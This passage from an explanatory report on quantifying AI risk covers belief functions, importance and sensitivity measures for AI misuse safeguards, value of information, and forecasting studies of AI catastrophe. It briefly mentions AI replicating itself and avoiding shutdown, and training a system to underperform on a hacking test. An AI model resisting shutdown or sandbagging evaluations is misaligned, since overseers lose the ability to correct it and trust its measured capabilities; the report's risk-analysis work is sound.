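conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 1 − 0.29 so they add up to one again. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], with Belief and Plausibility both at 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with Belief at 0.03 and Plausibility at 0.32.

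If the experts assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The triplets don't conflict, and the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 0.32. In a third version, the analyst uses the triplets from the first version but considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the remainder to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

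| What the rest of each expert's confidence means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. The result depends more on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80% than on the choice of rule, which is a good reason to ask them.

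The 0.042 in the second row is lower than either expert's own figure because Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources of evidence. With no ignorance, the rule is equivalent to starting from even odds and multiplying by each expert's odds, so any estimate below 50% lowers the result. This is reasonable for two unrelated tests of the same thing, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so a second expert who agrees with the first adds little new evidence. For such cases Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which in this example is the same as the geometric mean of odds and gives 17%.

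### Objections to Dempster's rule

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, produced the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule, which Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The only diagnosis that both allow is the tumour, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the tumour becomes certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would give the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and leave the rest as ignorance.

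If a sceptic about AI risk gives 99% to negligible harm and 1% to a serious but recoverable disaster, and a pessimist gives 99% to extinction and 1% to the same disaster, combining their forecasts with Dempster's rule gives 100% to the recoverable disaster.

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. According to *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistical software package, R. Haenni showed in 2005 that the strange result comes more from how the example models the situation than from the rule. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a weight of exactly zero and assigns no weight to ignorance. If each moved one percentage point from their main diagnosis to ignorance, Dempster's rule would give meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour 1.5%. This answer is sensible, but such a small change in the inputs cuts the tumour's figure from 100% to 1.5%, so the rule is risky to use with rough expert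 judgements.

Critics also dispute what Belief and Plausibility mean. Sentz and Ferson describe them as lower and upper bounds on the true probability. Lohn, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, warns that this reading can fail once an analyst has combined conflicting sources. It fails for the two experts, because Dempster's rule puts both "bounds" at 0.042 when neither expert thinks the figure is below 0.15. Pearl, though a frequent critic of the theory, grants that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

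Lohn concedes that different rules can lead to strange and varied results, which he calls an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they may prove less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His main argument is that Belief and Plausibility help people think and communicate about risk. However, a high Plausibility quoted alone may be mistaken for a warning when it only reflects ignorance, because under complete ignorance every catastrophe has a Plausibility of 1, and so does its absence.

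### Possibility theory and sets of probabilities

*Possibility theory* gives each value a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. The possibility of a set of values is the highest degree in the set, not the sum. Suppose the possibility is 1 for 20 capable groups and falls steadily to 0 for 100. The possibility of more than 60 groups is then 0.5. A second measure, *necessity*, is one minus the possibility of the opposite, so the necessity of 60 or fewer is also 0.5. Kutej and Rass consider such methods useful for vague expert knowledge, but note that their settings depend heavily on expert judgement and are hard to check. Cooke (2004), in *The anatomy of the squizzel*, asks what assigning a degree of possibility commits someone to. One attempt to define it through choices implies, roughly, that only the best or worst outcome of an action matters. Under that definition, someone who prefers $100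 to an even bet of winning or losing $1 million would also have to prefer $100 to an even chance of $1 million or $99.

*Imprecise probability* replaces a single distribution with a set of them. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) explains that the philosopher and statistician Peter Walley defined the lower probability of an event as the highest price a person would pay for a bet that returns one unit if the event happens. The upper probability is one minus the lower probability that the event doesn't happen. Someone whose lower and upper probabilities for an attack next year are 0.07% and 13% would pay up to 7 cents for a ticket worth $100 after an attack, but wouldn't sell one for less than $13. New data update each distribution in the set by Bayes' theorem. If the set contains all Beta(α, β) priors with α + β = 2, the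 mean failure rate could be almost anything from 0 to 1 before testing, but after 1,000 tests without a failure it is at most 0.2%. Without such a restriction on the set, data don't narrow the range, because the set always contains a prior strong enough to outweigh them. Even a narrow set may not settle a decision, since one option can be better under some distributions and worse under others.

### The case for staying with probability

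O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty and that the real difficulty is eliciting it from experts. They were responding to a set of "challenge problems" that, in their view, misrepresented what experts can realistically provide. An expert who says only that the chance of success is between 0.0001 and 0.01 could answer further questions, such as whether they would rather bet on it being above or below 0.001. After a few such answers, the analyst no longer needs the uniform distribution. Cooke supports this with experience. Delft University of Technology had carried out or taken part in more than 10,000 elicitations, he reports, without meeting a problem like the challenge problems. (His classical model relies on such elicitations, so he is not a neutral witness.)

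The probabilists also recognise that an expert's few answers don't determine a whole distribution. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) criticise the usual practice of fitting a convenient distribution to those answers and ignoring the many others that would fit. Their earlier paper uses a Bayesian method to quantify this imprecision. The two camps therefore agree on the problem but disagree about whether to put probabilities on the candidate distributions or only bound them.

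Ferson replies that in public health and environmental protection, a risk analysis should estimate how often harm will happen, not how an analyst feels about it. He admits that most probability theorists had abandoned this view of probability. His standard is reasonable for pollution or common cyberattacks, where frequencies exist and data can bound them, but it is much harder to apply to the loss of human control over AI, which has no such frequency. The case for replacing probability with bounds on frequencies is therefore weakest for the AI risks people know least about.

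In practice, bounds are often too wide to guide a choice. If a regulator required the 95th percentile of the attack rate to be below 0.1, an upper bound of 1.7 would not show whether the requirement was met. But the bound does show that the answer depends on an assumption about the inputs, which a reader could not tell from the single figure of 0.14.

### When each method earns its cost

Intervals take minutes to calculate and are worth trying first. If the best decision is the same at both ends of the interval, the analyst can stop there. For example, an organisation that would act only if it expected more than one attack a year needs no simulation when the highest credible rate is 0.6 attacks a year.

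P-boxes require more work and special software. They are most useful when there are data on individual inputs but not on the shapes of their distributions or how they depend on one another, as in models of cybercrime. An analyst can also run an ordinary simulation and compare the results. If the p-box is only slightly wider, the missing knowledge about dependence hardly matters.

Lohn's simplest proposal, which would take almost no extra effort, is to keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would distinguish between the two experts who both say 25%, and nobody would have to combine them with Dempster's rule. That rule is worth using only for sources that are clearly independent, and then alongside Yager's rule, since a large gap between the two results is a sign of serious conflict between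 the sources.

A set of probabilities works well when there are a few rival models that nobody can weight convincingly. The NRC in effect used one when it reported separate results for Surry from two estimates of earthquake hazard. AI forecasters could do the same with a model in which test results carry over to real attacks and one in which they don't. Possibility theory is harder to recommend for AI risk, because few decision-makers would know what to do with a possibility of 0.5.

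None of these methods helps with dangers that nobody has thought of. Kutej and Rass treat this kind of ignorance as a separate category, in which an analyst can't meaningfully give even a plausible range. An interval or a p-box covers only the scenarios in the model, so its bounds, like a single probability, can be too low if the model leaves out a danger.

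## Which inputs drive the estimate and its uncertainty?

The inputs that contribute most to a risk can differ completely from those that contribute most to the uncertainty about it. In the hypothetical attack model, halving any of the three inputs halves the attack rate, so in that sense they contribute equally to the risk. But the chance of success contributes far more to the uncertainty than the number of attempts does, because its 90% range spans a factor of 100 rather than a factor of 4.

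Murray and colleagues hope that AI risk models will reveal bottlenecks on the path to harm, where safeguards would do the most good, and large sources of uncertainty, where more testing would help most. Analysts have separate tools for the two tasks. *Importance measures* express how much one event or component contributes to total risk. *Sensitivity measures* express how much an input, or uncertainty about it, affects a model's result.

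### Four measures of importance

Suppose that someone wants an AI system's help with an attack. They get it if a filter and a human reviewer both miss the request, or if they have a stolen copy of the system without safeguards. The filter misses the request with probability 0.1 and the reviewer with probability 0.05, and the probability of a stolen copy is 0.001. If these events are independent, the total risk is

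Q = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)(1 − 0.001) = 0.005995

or about 0.006. For each event, let Q₁ be the risk if the event were certain to happen and Q₀ the risk if it were impossible. For a miss by the filter, Q₁ is 0.051 and Q₀ is 0.001. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define three common measures from these quantities:

Birnbaum's measure = Q₁ − Q₀

risk achievement worth = Q₁ / Q

risk reduction worth = Q / Q₀

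The *Fussell–Vesely* measure of an event is the probability, given that the harm has occurred, that the event was part of a combination sufficient to cause it. The two sufficient combinations here are (1) a miss by both safeguards and (2) a stolen copy.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses the request | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
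| Reviewer misses the request | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 17 |
| Attacker has a stolen copy | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 167 |

The safeguards rank first by Fussell–Vesely importance and risk reduction worth. About five in six successful requests get past both safeguards, and making either one perfect would cut the risk to a sixth of its current value. The stolen copy ranks first by risk achievement worth, because the risk would be 167 times as high if theft were certain.

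These rankings serve different decisions. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain most carefully. A developer with money for one upgrade should therefore consider the filter or the reviewer first, but should not let its protection against theft lapse. Fussell–Vesely also suits an investigator deciding where to look first after an incident.

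Birnbaum's measure gives the effect of a small change in an event's probability on the total risk. Cutting the probability of theft by 0.0005 would reduce the total risk by 8%, while the same cut to the filter's miss rate would reduce it by 0.4%. But 0.0005 is half the probability of theft but 1/200 of the filter's miss rate, so the two cuts are unlikely to be equally difficult. Haugen and Rausand note that Birnbaum's measure ignores the event's probability, which some consider a weakness. They suggest using it to decide which probabilities are worth getting good data for.

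Risk achievement worth has a similar weakness, because it gives the same score, 1/Q, to every event that can cause the harm on its own. A one-in-a-billion event of this kind would also score 167, although preventing it would barely reduce the risk.

### How reliable are the rankings?

US nuclear plants have used these measures to decide which equipment needs special treatment. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the NRC that analysts usually calculate them for one item at a time, although a group of items can matter even when no single item in it does. In the example, a software update that disabled both safeguards would multiply the risk by 167, far more than losing either one would. Such a failure is a realistic concern if both safeguards rely on the same AI model.

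The committee also called the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary. In some applications, equipment counted as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely value was above 0.1, if its risk achievement worth was above 100, or if its Fussell–Vesely value was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2. All three events in the example would qualify. Other applications used other thresholds, and the committee said the relationship between these choices and the frequency of reactor accidents was unknown.

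The usual calculation ignores uncertainty in the inputs. In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith (2012) studied a risk model of NASA's lunar missions. They could not separate important from unimportant elements with certainty because the uncertainty ranges for risk achievement worth overlapped so much. In the safeguard example, suppose 0.001 is only the median probability of theft, with an error factor of 10. The Fussell–Vesely value for theft could then be from 0.02 to 0.67 within the 90% range, and at the upper end theft would rank above the safeguards.

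When safeguards are dependent, switching one off changes the risk estimate differently from learning that it has failed. For the earlier pair of safeguards that share an unknown failure probability with a mean of 5%, the risk that both fail is 0.0048. If an operator switches one off for maintenance, the risk rises to 0.05, about 10 times as high. If one fails in use, the risk rises to 0.095, 20 times the original, because the failure is evidence that the other is weak too. Borgonovo and Smith's extended version of risk achievement worth includes this evidence. The factor of 10 is appropriate for planning maintenance and the factor of 20 for responding to a failure.

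### Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to study uncertainty is to set every input to its central value, then move one at a time to its low and high values. In the attack model, moving the number of groups across its 90% range changes the rate from 0.0033 to 0.03. Moving the number of attempts changes it from 0.005 to 0.02, and moving the chance of success changes it from 0.001 to 0.1. This method ranks the inputs correctly, but the highest rate it produces is 0.1, and there is an 8% chance that the true rate is higher.

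The method can fail completely if inputs interact. Suppose that either of two monitors is enough to stop an attack, and that the analyst starts by assuming both work. Turning off either monitor alone changes nothing. The analyst would conclude that neither matters, because the method never tests what happens when both are off.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, show how many combinations of inputs an analysis misses when it varies one input at a time. If three inputs form the sides of a cube, all the tested points lie within a sphere that just touches the cube's faces and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. They reviewed highly cited papers in many fields and found that many made the mistake of relying on this method.

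They also suggest why analysts still vary one input at a time. Any change in the result must then come from that input, and the model is less likely to crash. Varying all the inputs together may also produce a wider range than the client wants to see.

### Sobol indices

*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the result while all inputs vary together. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

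Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the model's result. To calculate it, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, repeats this for other values of Xᵢ, and measures how much the average varies. If the inputs are independent, the index is the share of the variance that learning Xᵢ would remove, on average. The *total index* is the share that would remain if the analyst learned every input except Xᵢ:

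Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input Xᵢ includes all interactions that involve Xᵢ. If each of the two monitors has a 50% chance of working, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3.

In the attack model, the log rate is the sum of the logs of the inputs, so the inputs don't interact on that scale. The chance of success contributes 76% of the variance of the log rate, the number of groups 17% and the number of attempts 7%. The sensitivity indices for the rate itself are quite different.

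| Input | Share of the variance of the log rate | First-order index for the rate | Total index for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 17% | 5% | 39% |
| Attempts per group | 7% | 2% | 18% |
| Chance of success | 76% | 50% | 93% |

The first-order indices for the rate add up to little more than half, and the rest comes from interactions between inputs. For example, an extra ten groups matter much more if attacks usually succeed than if they almost always fail. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

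For a rate with such a long tail, the logarithmic shares are usually the better guide. About half of the rate's variance comes from the highest 0.07% of its possible values. A simulation with 1,000 draws would often include none of these values, so its estimates of the indices could be far off.

### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is only one feature of a distribution. Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, proposed to measure how far the whole distribution of the result moves when the analyst learns an input:

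δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the result before the analyst learns Xᵢ, and f(y | Xᵢ) is the density afterwards. The integral is the area between the two curves, and E averages it over the possible values of Xᵢ. Delta is 0 if the result doesn't depend on the input, and it can't exceed 1. In the attack model, delta is about 0.47 for the chance of success, 0.15 for the number of groups and 0.09 for the number of attempts.

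These values are the same for the rate and for its logarithm. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) explains that measures of this type don't change when an analyst converts the result to another scale, whereas Sobol indices generally stay the same only when the units or the zero point change. This is an advantage for AI risk, where one analyst may report attacks per year and another the logarithm of expected damage.

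The disadvantage is that the deltas of separate inputs don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of a total. In Borgonovo's applications, the least important inputs were the same under delta and the variance-based measures, but the ranking of the most important ones differed.

### When inputs are correlated

If inputs are correlated, learning one also gives the analyst information about the others. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, examine a model whose output equals one input, X₁, and whose formula does not include a second input, X₂. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, X₂ has a first-order index of 0.64, because knowing it would remove 64% of the variance. Its total index is zero, because knowing X₂ removes no further variance once X₁ is known.

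For example, an AI system's score on a hacking test could predict attackers' chance of success well without affecting it. Measuring the score would then reduce uncertainty, but training the system to do badly on the test would not make anyone safer.

*Shapley effects* divide the variance among correlated inputs into shares that are never negative and add up to 100%. They come from a method in game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. Each input's share is the extra variance it explains when it becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. In the example, X₁ gets 68% and X₂ gets 32%.

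In the attack model, suppose that the logarithms of the inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The indices for the log rate become:

| Input | Share if independent | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 17% | 57% | 7% | 27% |
| Attempts per group | 7% | 48% | 3% | 20% |
| Chance of success | 76% | 86% | 30% | 53% |

The number of attempts now has a first-order index of 48% because learning it would reveal a lot about the other two inputs. Its own uncertainty is no larger than before. The first-order index is the right guide for an analyst who can study only one input, and the total index is right for one who expects to learn the other two anyway. The Shapley effect is a useful compromise for reporting, and analysts can safely hold an input constant if its Shapley effect is near zero.

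### Removing randomness first

The indices change if an analyst calculates them for the number of attacks next year instead of the attack rate. In the running example, Poisson randomness accounts for 69% of the variance in that number, and the first-order index of the chance of success falls from 50% to 15%. Over ten years at a constant rate, randomness would account for only 18% of the variance. The analyst knows equally little about the inputs in both cases, so indices that include randomness are a poor guide to which inputs need more research.

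Straub and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over the random inputs first, where this is valid, and calculating the indices only for the epistemic ones. In the attack model, this means analysing λ. Their model of flood protection on the Danube has 14 epistemic inputs and hundreds of random variables, such as which dikes hold in a given flood. For each set of epistemic values, they ran 3,600 simulations to average over the random variables. They report first-order indices for three of the epistemic inputs: 0.34 for indirect damage, 0.05 for the height of the dikes and 0.01 for a coefficient for the flow through a broken dike.

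The result depends on how the analyst classifies each input. If the spread in the chance of success is known variation between attempts, averaging removes it. The number of groups then accounts for 72% of the remaining variance of the log rate, and the number of attempts for 28%.

Even an input with a high index may not affect a decision. In a Swiss study of three possible sites for nuclear waste, the speed at which the rock is rising strongly affected the estimated probability that erosion would expose the waste at each site. But the same site was the safest at every plausible speed, so learning the true speed would not have changed the choice, and the input's value of information was zero.

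### What drives SaferAI's estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes both kinds of analysis for SaferAI's nine attack scenarios. To explain *uplift*, the increase in risk caused by access to AI, SaferAI's analysts used Shapley values, but to divide up the change in risk instead of its variance. Because the four factors multiply, they worked with logarithms, and each factor's share is

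share = ln(mean with AI / mean without AI) / sum of the absolute values of all four logarithms

If AI doubles the number of groups, leaves the number of attempts unchanged, quadruples the chance of success and halves the damage per attack, expected damage rises fourfold. The shares are 25% for the number of groups, 0% for the number of attempts, 50% for the chance of success and −25% for the damage per attack.

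None of the four factors was the main driver in all nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be negligible or negative in another. The number of attempts was never the largest factor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of attracting the police and attackers' lack of infrastructure. The importance of each attack step to the chance of success also varied by scenario. Getting into the victim's network was among the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative share in others. Some negative shares may reflect the simulated experts' narrow ranges more than any real effect of AI.

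The calculation also uses the mean of each factor separately, which leaves out dependence between factors. In the earlier example of a sceptic and a worried expert, leaving it out halved the mean attack rate. If AI makes experts' estimates of several factors rise together, the shares don't include the part of the uplift that comes from this dependence.

To measure how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, the analysts calculated Borgonovo's delta for each one at each level of AI capability. They found that learning any single factor would not determine total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. That finding alone doesn't show that the contributions are similar. In the attack model, learning the chance of success would not determine the rate either, yet that input accounts for 76% of the variance of the rate's logarithm.

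The deltas could also be similar because the simulation draws all factors from one expert at a time. A high value for one factor makes it more likely that the draw came from a worried expert, whose other values are probably high too. Suppose two experts are each certain of their own numbers and disagree tenfold about damage but only slightly about the number of attempts. Learning either factor would reveal which expert the simulation had chosen, so both would have the same delta, even though research on the number of attempts could be much less useful than research on damage. The analysts could check for this by calculating the deltas separately for each expert.

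### What the measures cannot detect

All these measures depend on the ranges analysts and experts provide. If an overconfident expert had given the chance of success an error factor of 3 instead of 10, its share of the variance of the log rate would have been 42% instead of 76%, equal to the share for the number of groups. An input can therefore look unimportant because someone was too sure of it. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether modellers have inflated or deflated the uncertainty in their inputs, which some may do to get a more convenient result.

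A pathway missing from the model gets no score, and its absence distorts the scores of everything else. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave the example of plants whose risk assessments covered fires and human performance incompletely. If the analyst in the safeguard example had overlooked a route with probability 0.02, in which an employee gives an attacker direct access, the true risk would be 0.026 instead of 0.006. Including that route would lower the Fussell–Vesely value of the filter and the reviewer from 0.83 to 0.19, and the route itself would rank first, at 0.77.

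SaferAI's models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, so they contain no factor for the chance that a developer's safeguards keep attackers out. The analysts suggest adding one as safeguards improve. Without it, neither the Shapley shares nor the deltas can measure how much safeguards matter, or how much of the uncertainty about AI-enabled attacks comes from not knowing whether safeguards work.

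## Which new evidence would be worth its cost?

Sensitivity measures rank the unknowns in a risk model, but they don't show how much it is worth to learn about each one. That depends on the *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it further in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

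Let u(X, d) be the payoff from decision d when the uncertain inputs have the values X. The expected value of perfect information about all the inputs is

E[max u(X, d)] − max E[u(X, d)]

where E averages over X and "max" picks the best decision. In the first term, the decision-maker learns X and then chooses. In the second, they have to make one choice for all possible values of X. For perfect information about a single input Xᵢ, the formula becomes

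E[max E(u | Xᵢ)] − max E[u]

because the decision-maker learns Xᵢ but still has to average over the other inputs. For an imperfect study with result Z, it is

E[max E(u | Z)] − max E[u]

None of the three values can be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore what they learn. As Straub and colleagues point out, perfect information about an input is worth at least as much as any study of that input, so its value is an upper limit on the study's budget.

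Information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision. In an example from Straub and colleagues, an owner chooses between three systems of flood or storm protection:

| € million | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Expected damage | 5.31 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Total | 18.31 | 15.84 | 17.12 |

The owner should choose the second system. If the strengths of the three systems are independent, studying the third system's strength has no value, because that system's price alone is higher than the second system's total cost. Studying the first system's strength could be valuable, because that system's total cost could fall below €15.84 million if it proved stronger than expected.

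### A safeguard against AI-assisted attacks

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and prevents 80% of the attacks in the hypothetical attack model, and each attack costs $1 billion. At an attack rate of λ per year, the safeguard saves an average of $800 million × λ a year. At the mean rate of 0.036, that is about $29 million, for an expected net gain of $9.1 million a year, so a regulator who wants the lowest expected cost should require the safeguard.

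The safeguard saves more than it costs only if the rate is above 20/800 = 0.025. There is a 72% chance that the true rate is lower. In those cases the rate averages 0.0076, so the safeguard saves an average of $6.1 million, which is $13.9 million less than it costs. A regulator who knew the true rate would avoid this loss, so perfect information is worth 0.72 × $13.9 million, or about $10 million a year.

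If the regulator learns only the chance of success per attempt, the safeguard is worth buying when that chance is above 0.0018. There is a 67% probability that it is lower, in which case buying the safeguard wastes $12.7 million on average. Knowing the chance of success is therefore worth about $8.5 million a year.

| What the regulator learns first | Value per year |
|---|---|
| All three inputs | $10.0 million |
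| Chance of success per attempt | $8.5 million |
| Number of groups and attempts per group | $3.8 million |
| Number of groups | $2.8 million |
| Attempts per group | $1.0 million |

The values of learning each of the three inputs alone add up to $12.3 million, which is more than the value of learning all three together. Once the regulator knows the chance of success, learning the other two inputs adds only $1.5 million, because they would seldom reverse the decision.

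The value of new evidence depends as much on the safeguard's price as on the uncertainty. If the safeguard cost $1 million a year, almost any plausible rate would justify it, and perfect information would be worth only about $40,000. At $29 million, where adopting it and forgoing it look about equally good, the same information would be worth about $17 million.

Someone who knew in advance whether an attack would happen next year could do better still by paying for the safeguard only when it was needed. That knowledge would be worth about $19 million, but no study can provide it, because the model treats the timing of attacks as random. For the same reason, Straub and colleagues usually calculate the value of information only for the epistemic inputs.

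### The value of an imperfect study

An *uplift study* compares how well people do a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without AI. Suppose such a study estimates the chance of success to within a certain factor of the truth 90% of the time.

| Error of the study | Value per year |
|---|---|
| None | $8.5 million |
| Within a factor of 3 | $7.5 million |
| Within a factor of 10 | $5.4 million |
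| Within a factor of 100 | $2.5 million |

Even a rough study is valuable here because so little is known beforehand. But the participants may be unrepresentative by chance, and success in a laboratory may not carry over to real attacks, and these two errors add up. If the first error is within a factor of 3 and the second within a factor of 10, the study is worth about $4.9 million. Recruiting an unlimited number of participants would remove the first error but raise the value only to $5.4 million. Money for a larger sample would probably be better spent on making the task more realistic.

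These values are for one year. A $4 million study of the number of groups would not pay for itself in one year, but it would if the result stayed valid for two. AI capabilities are changing quickly, so the result may not stay valid that long.

### Tests that cannot separate the hypotheses

For this decision, the regulator doesn't need the exact chance of success, only whether it is above or below 0.0018. Suppose that an evaluation gives a "high" or "low" result. Acting on a "low" result avoids waste if the chance really is low but gives up protection if it is high. The value of the test, in millions of dollars a year, is

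8.5 × P(low result if the chance is low) − 17.6 × P(low result if the chance is high)

or zero if this is negative. The 17.6 is the one-third probability that the chance of success is high multiplied by the $53 million that the safeguard would then save after its cost.

| Accuracy of the test in both cases | Value per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | $8.5 million |
| 90% | $5.9 million |
| 80% | $3.3 million |
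| 70% | $0.7 million |
| 65% | 0 |

A test with 65% accuracy would be worth nothing by itself, because even after a "low" result, the expected attack rate would be 0.026, just high enough to justify the safeguard. Two such tests with independent errors would be worth $1.4 million together, because two "low" results would reverse the decision.

Planners can therefore go wrong if they consider one study at a time. Agrell and Dahl study how to choose a sequence of experiments on the reliability of a structure, where each experiment may depend on earlier results. Finding the best strategy takes a lot of computation, so in practice they look only one step ahead and pick the experiment expected to leave the least uncertainty about the probability of failure. A planner who also looked one step ahead, but judged tests by their financial value, would reject both of the 65% tests.

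A test can also lose its value by being too easy. Suppose an AI system would solve every task in a hacking test with 99% probability if attackers' chance of success is high, and with 95% probability if it is low. A perfect score is then almost no evidence either way. A lower score would be strong evidence that attackers' chance is low, but it is so unlikely that the test is worth only $0.25 million. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, so that testing stronger systems would require longer tasks.

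### Questions that might change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has applied a related idea to disagreement about AI catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate they organised in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The concerned participants specialised in AI safety and related research.

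At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the medians moved only to 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

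The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They turned the best into forecasting questions, most of them to be answered by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how probable a catastrophe would be after it. The researchers then calculated how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average, using the *entropy* of a probability p:

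H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when a probability is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5. In one example, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% probability. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. On average, learning the answer would reduce the entropy of her estimate by about 2%.

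That is typical of the best questions for the concerned group. For the median participant in each group, the figures for some of the questions were:

| Event by 2030 | Probability (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
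| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers declare a war that lasts at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not come from the same person.)

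The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This question helps predict one's own views, but it doesn't identify the evidence that would change them.

The first question in the table did the most to bring the groups together. In one typical pair, the sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more so, while a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The groups would come closer mainly if nothing alarming happened by 2030. If the probability of "yes" is 22%, which is between the pair's own estimates, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. The researchers, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%, or 1.2 points.

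These figures measure changes in belief, not how much those changes would improve decisions. One sceptic thought "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. For anyone who agrees, the answer to a question could close most of the gap between the groups without improving any decision. But a small change in belief could be very valuable if it reversed an expensive decision.

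Quick conditional forecasts can also be unreliable. FRI asked the concerned group how likely catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters with rising death tolls. Their median estimate was 37% in a version that took about ten minutes and 17% in one that took about an hour. In the longer version, they gave a higher estimate for the case where the disasters did not occur.

### Finding better questions

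Good cruxes, meaning events that would change a forecaster's risk estimate, are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 and then named plausible earlier events that would change that estimate. The events formed a tree, with each branch showing how much more or less likely extinction would become. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters forecast the answers.

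The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Its answer would remove 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty. The answer to the best of the popular questions, about success in aligning very advanced AI, would remove 0.28%.

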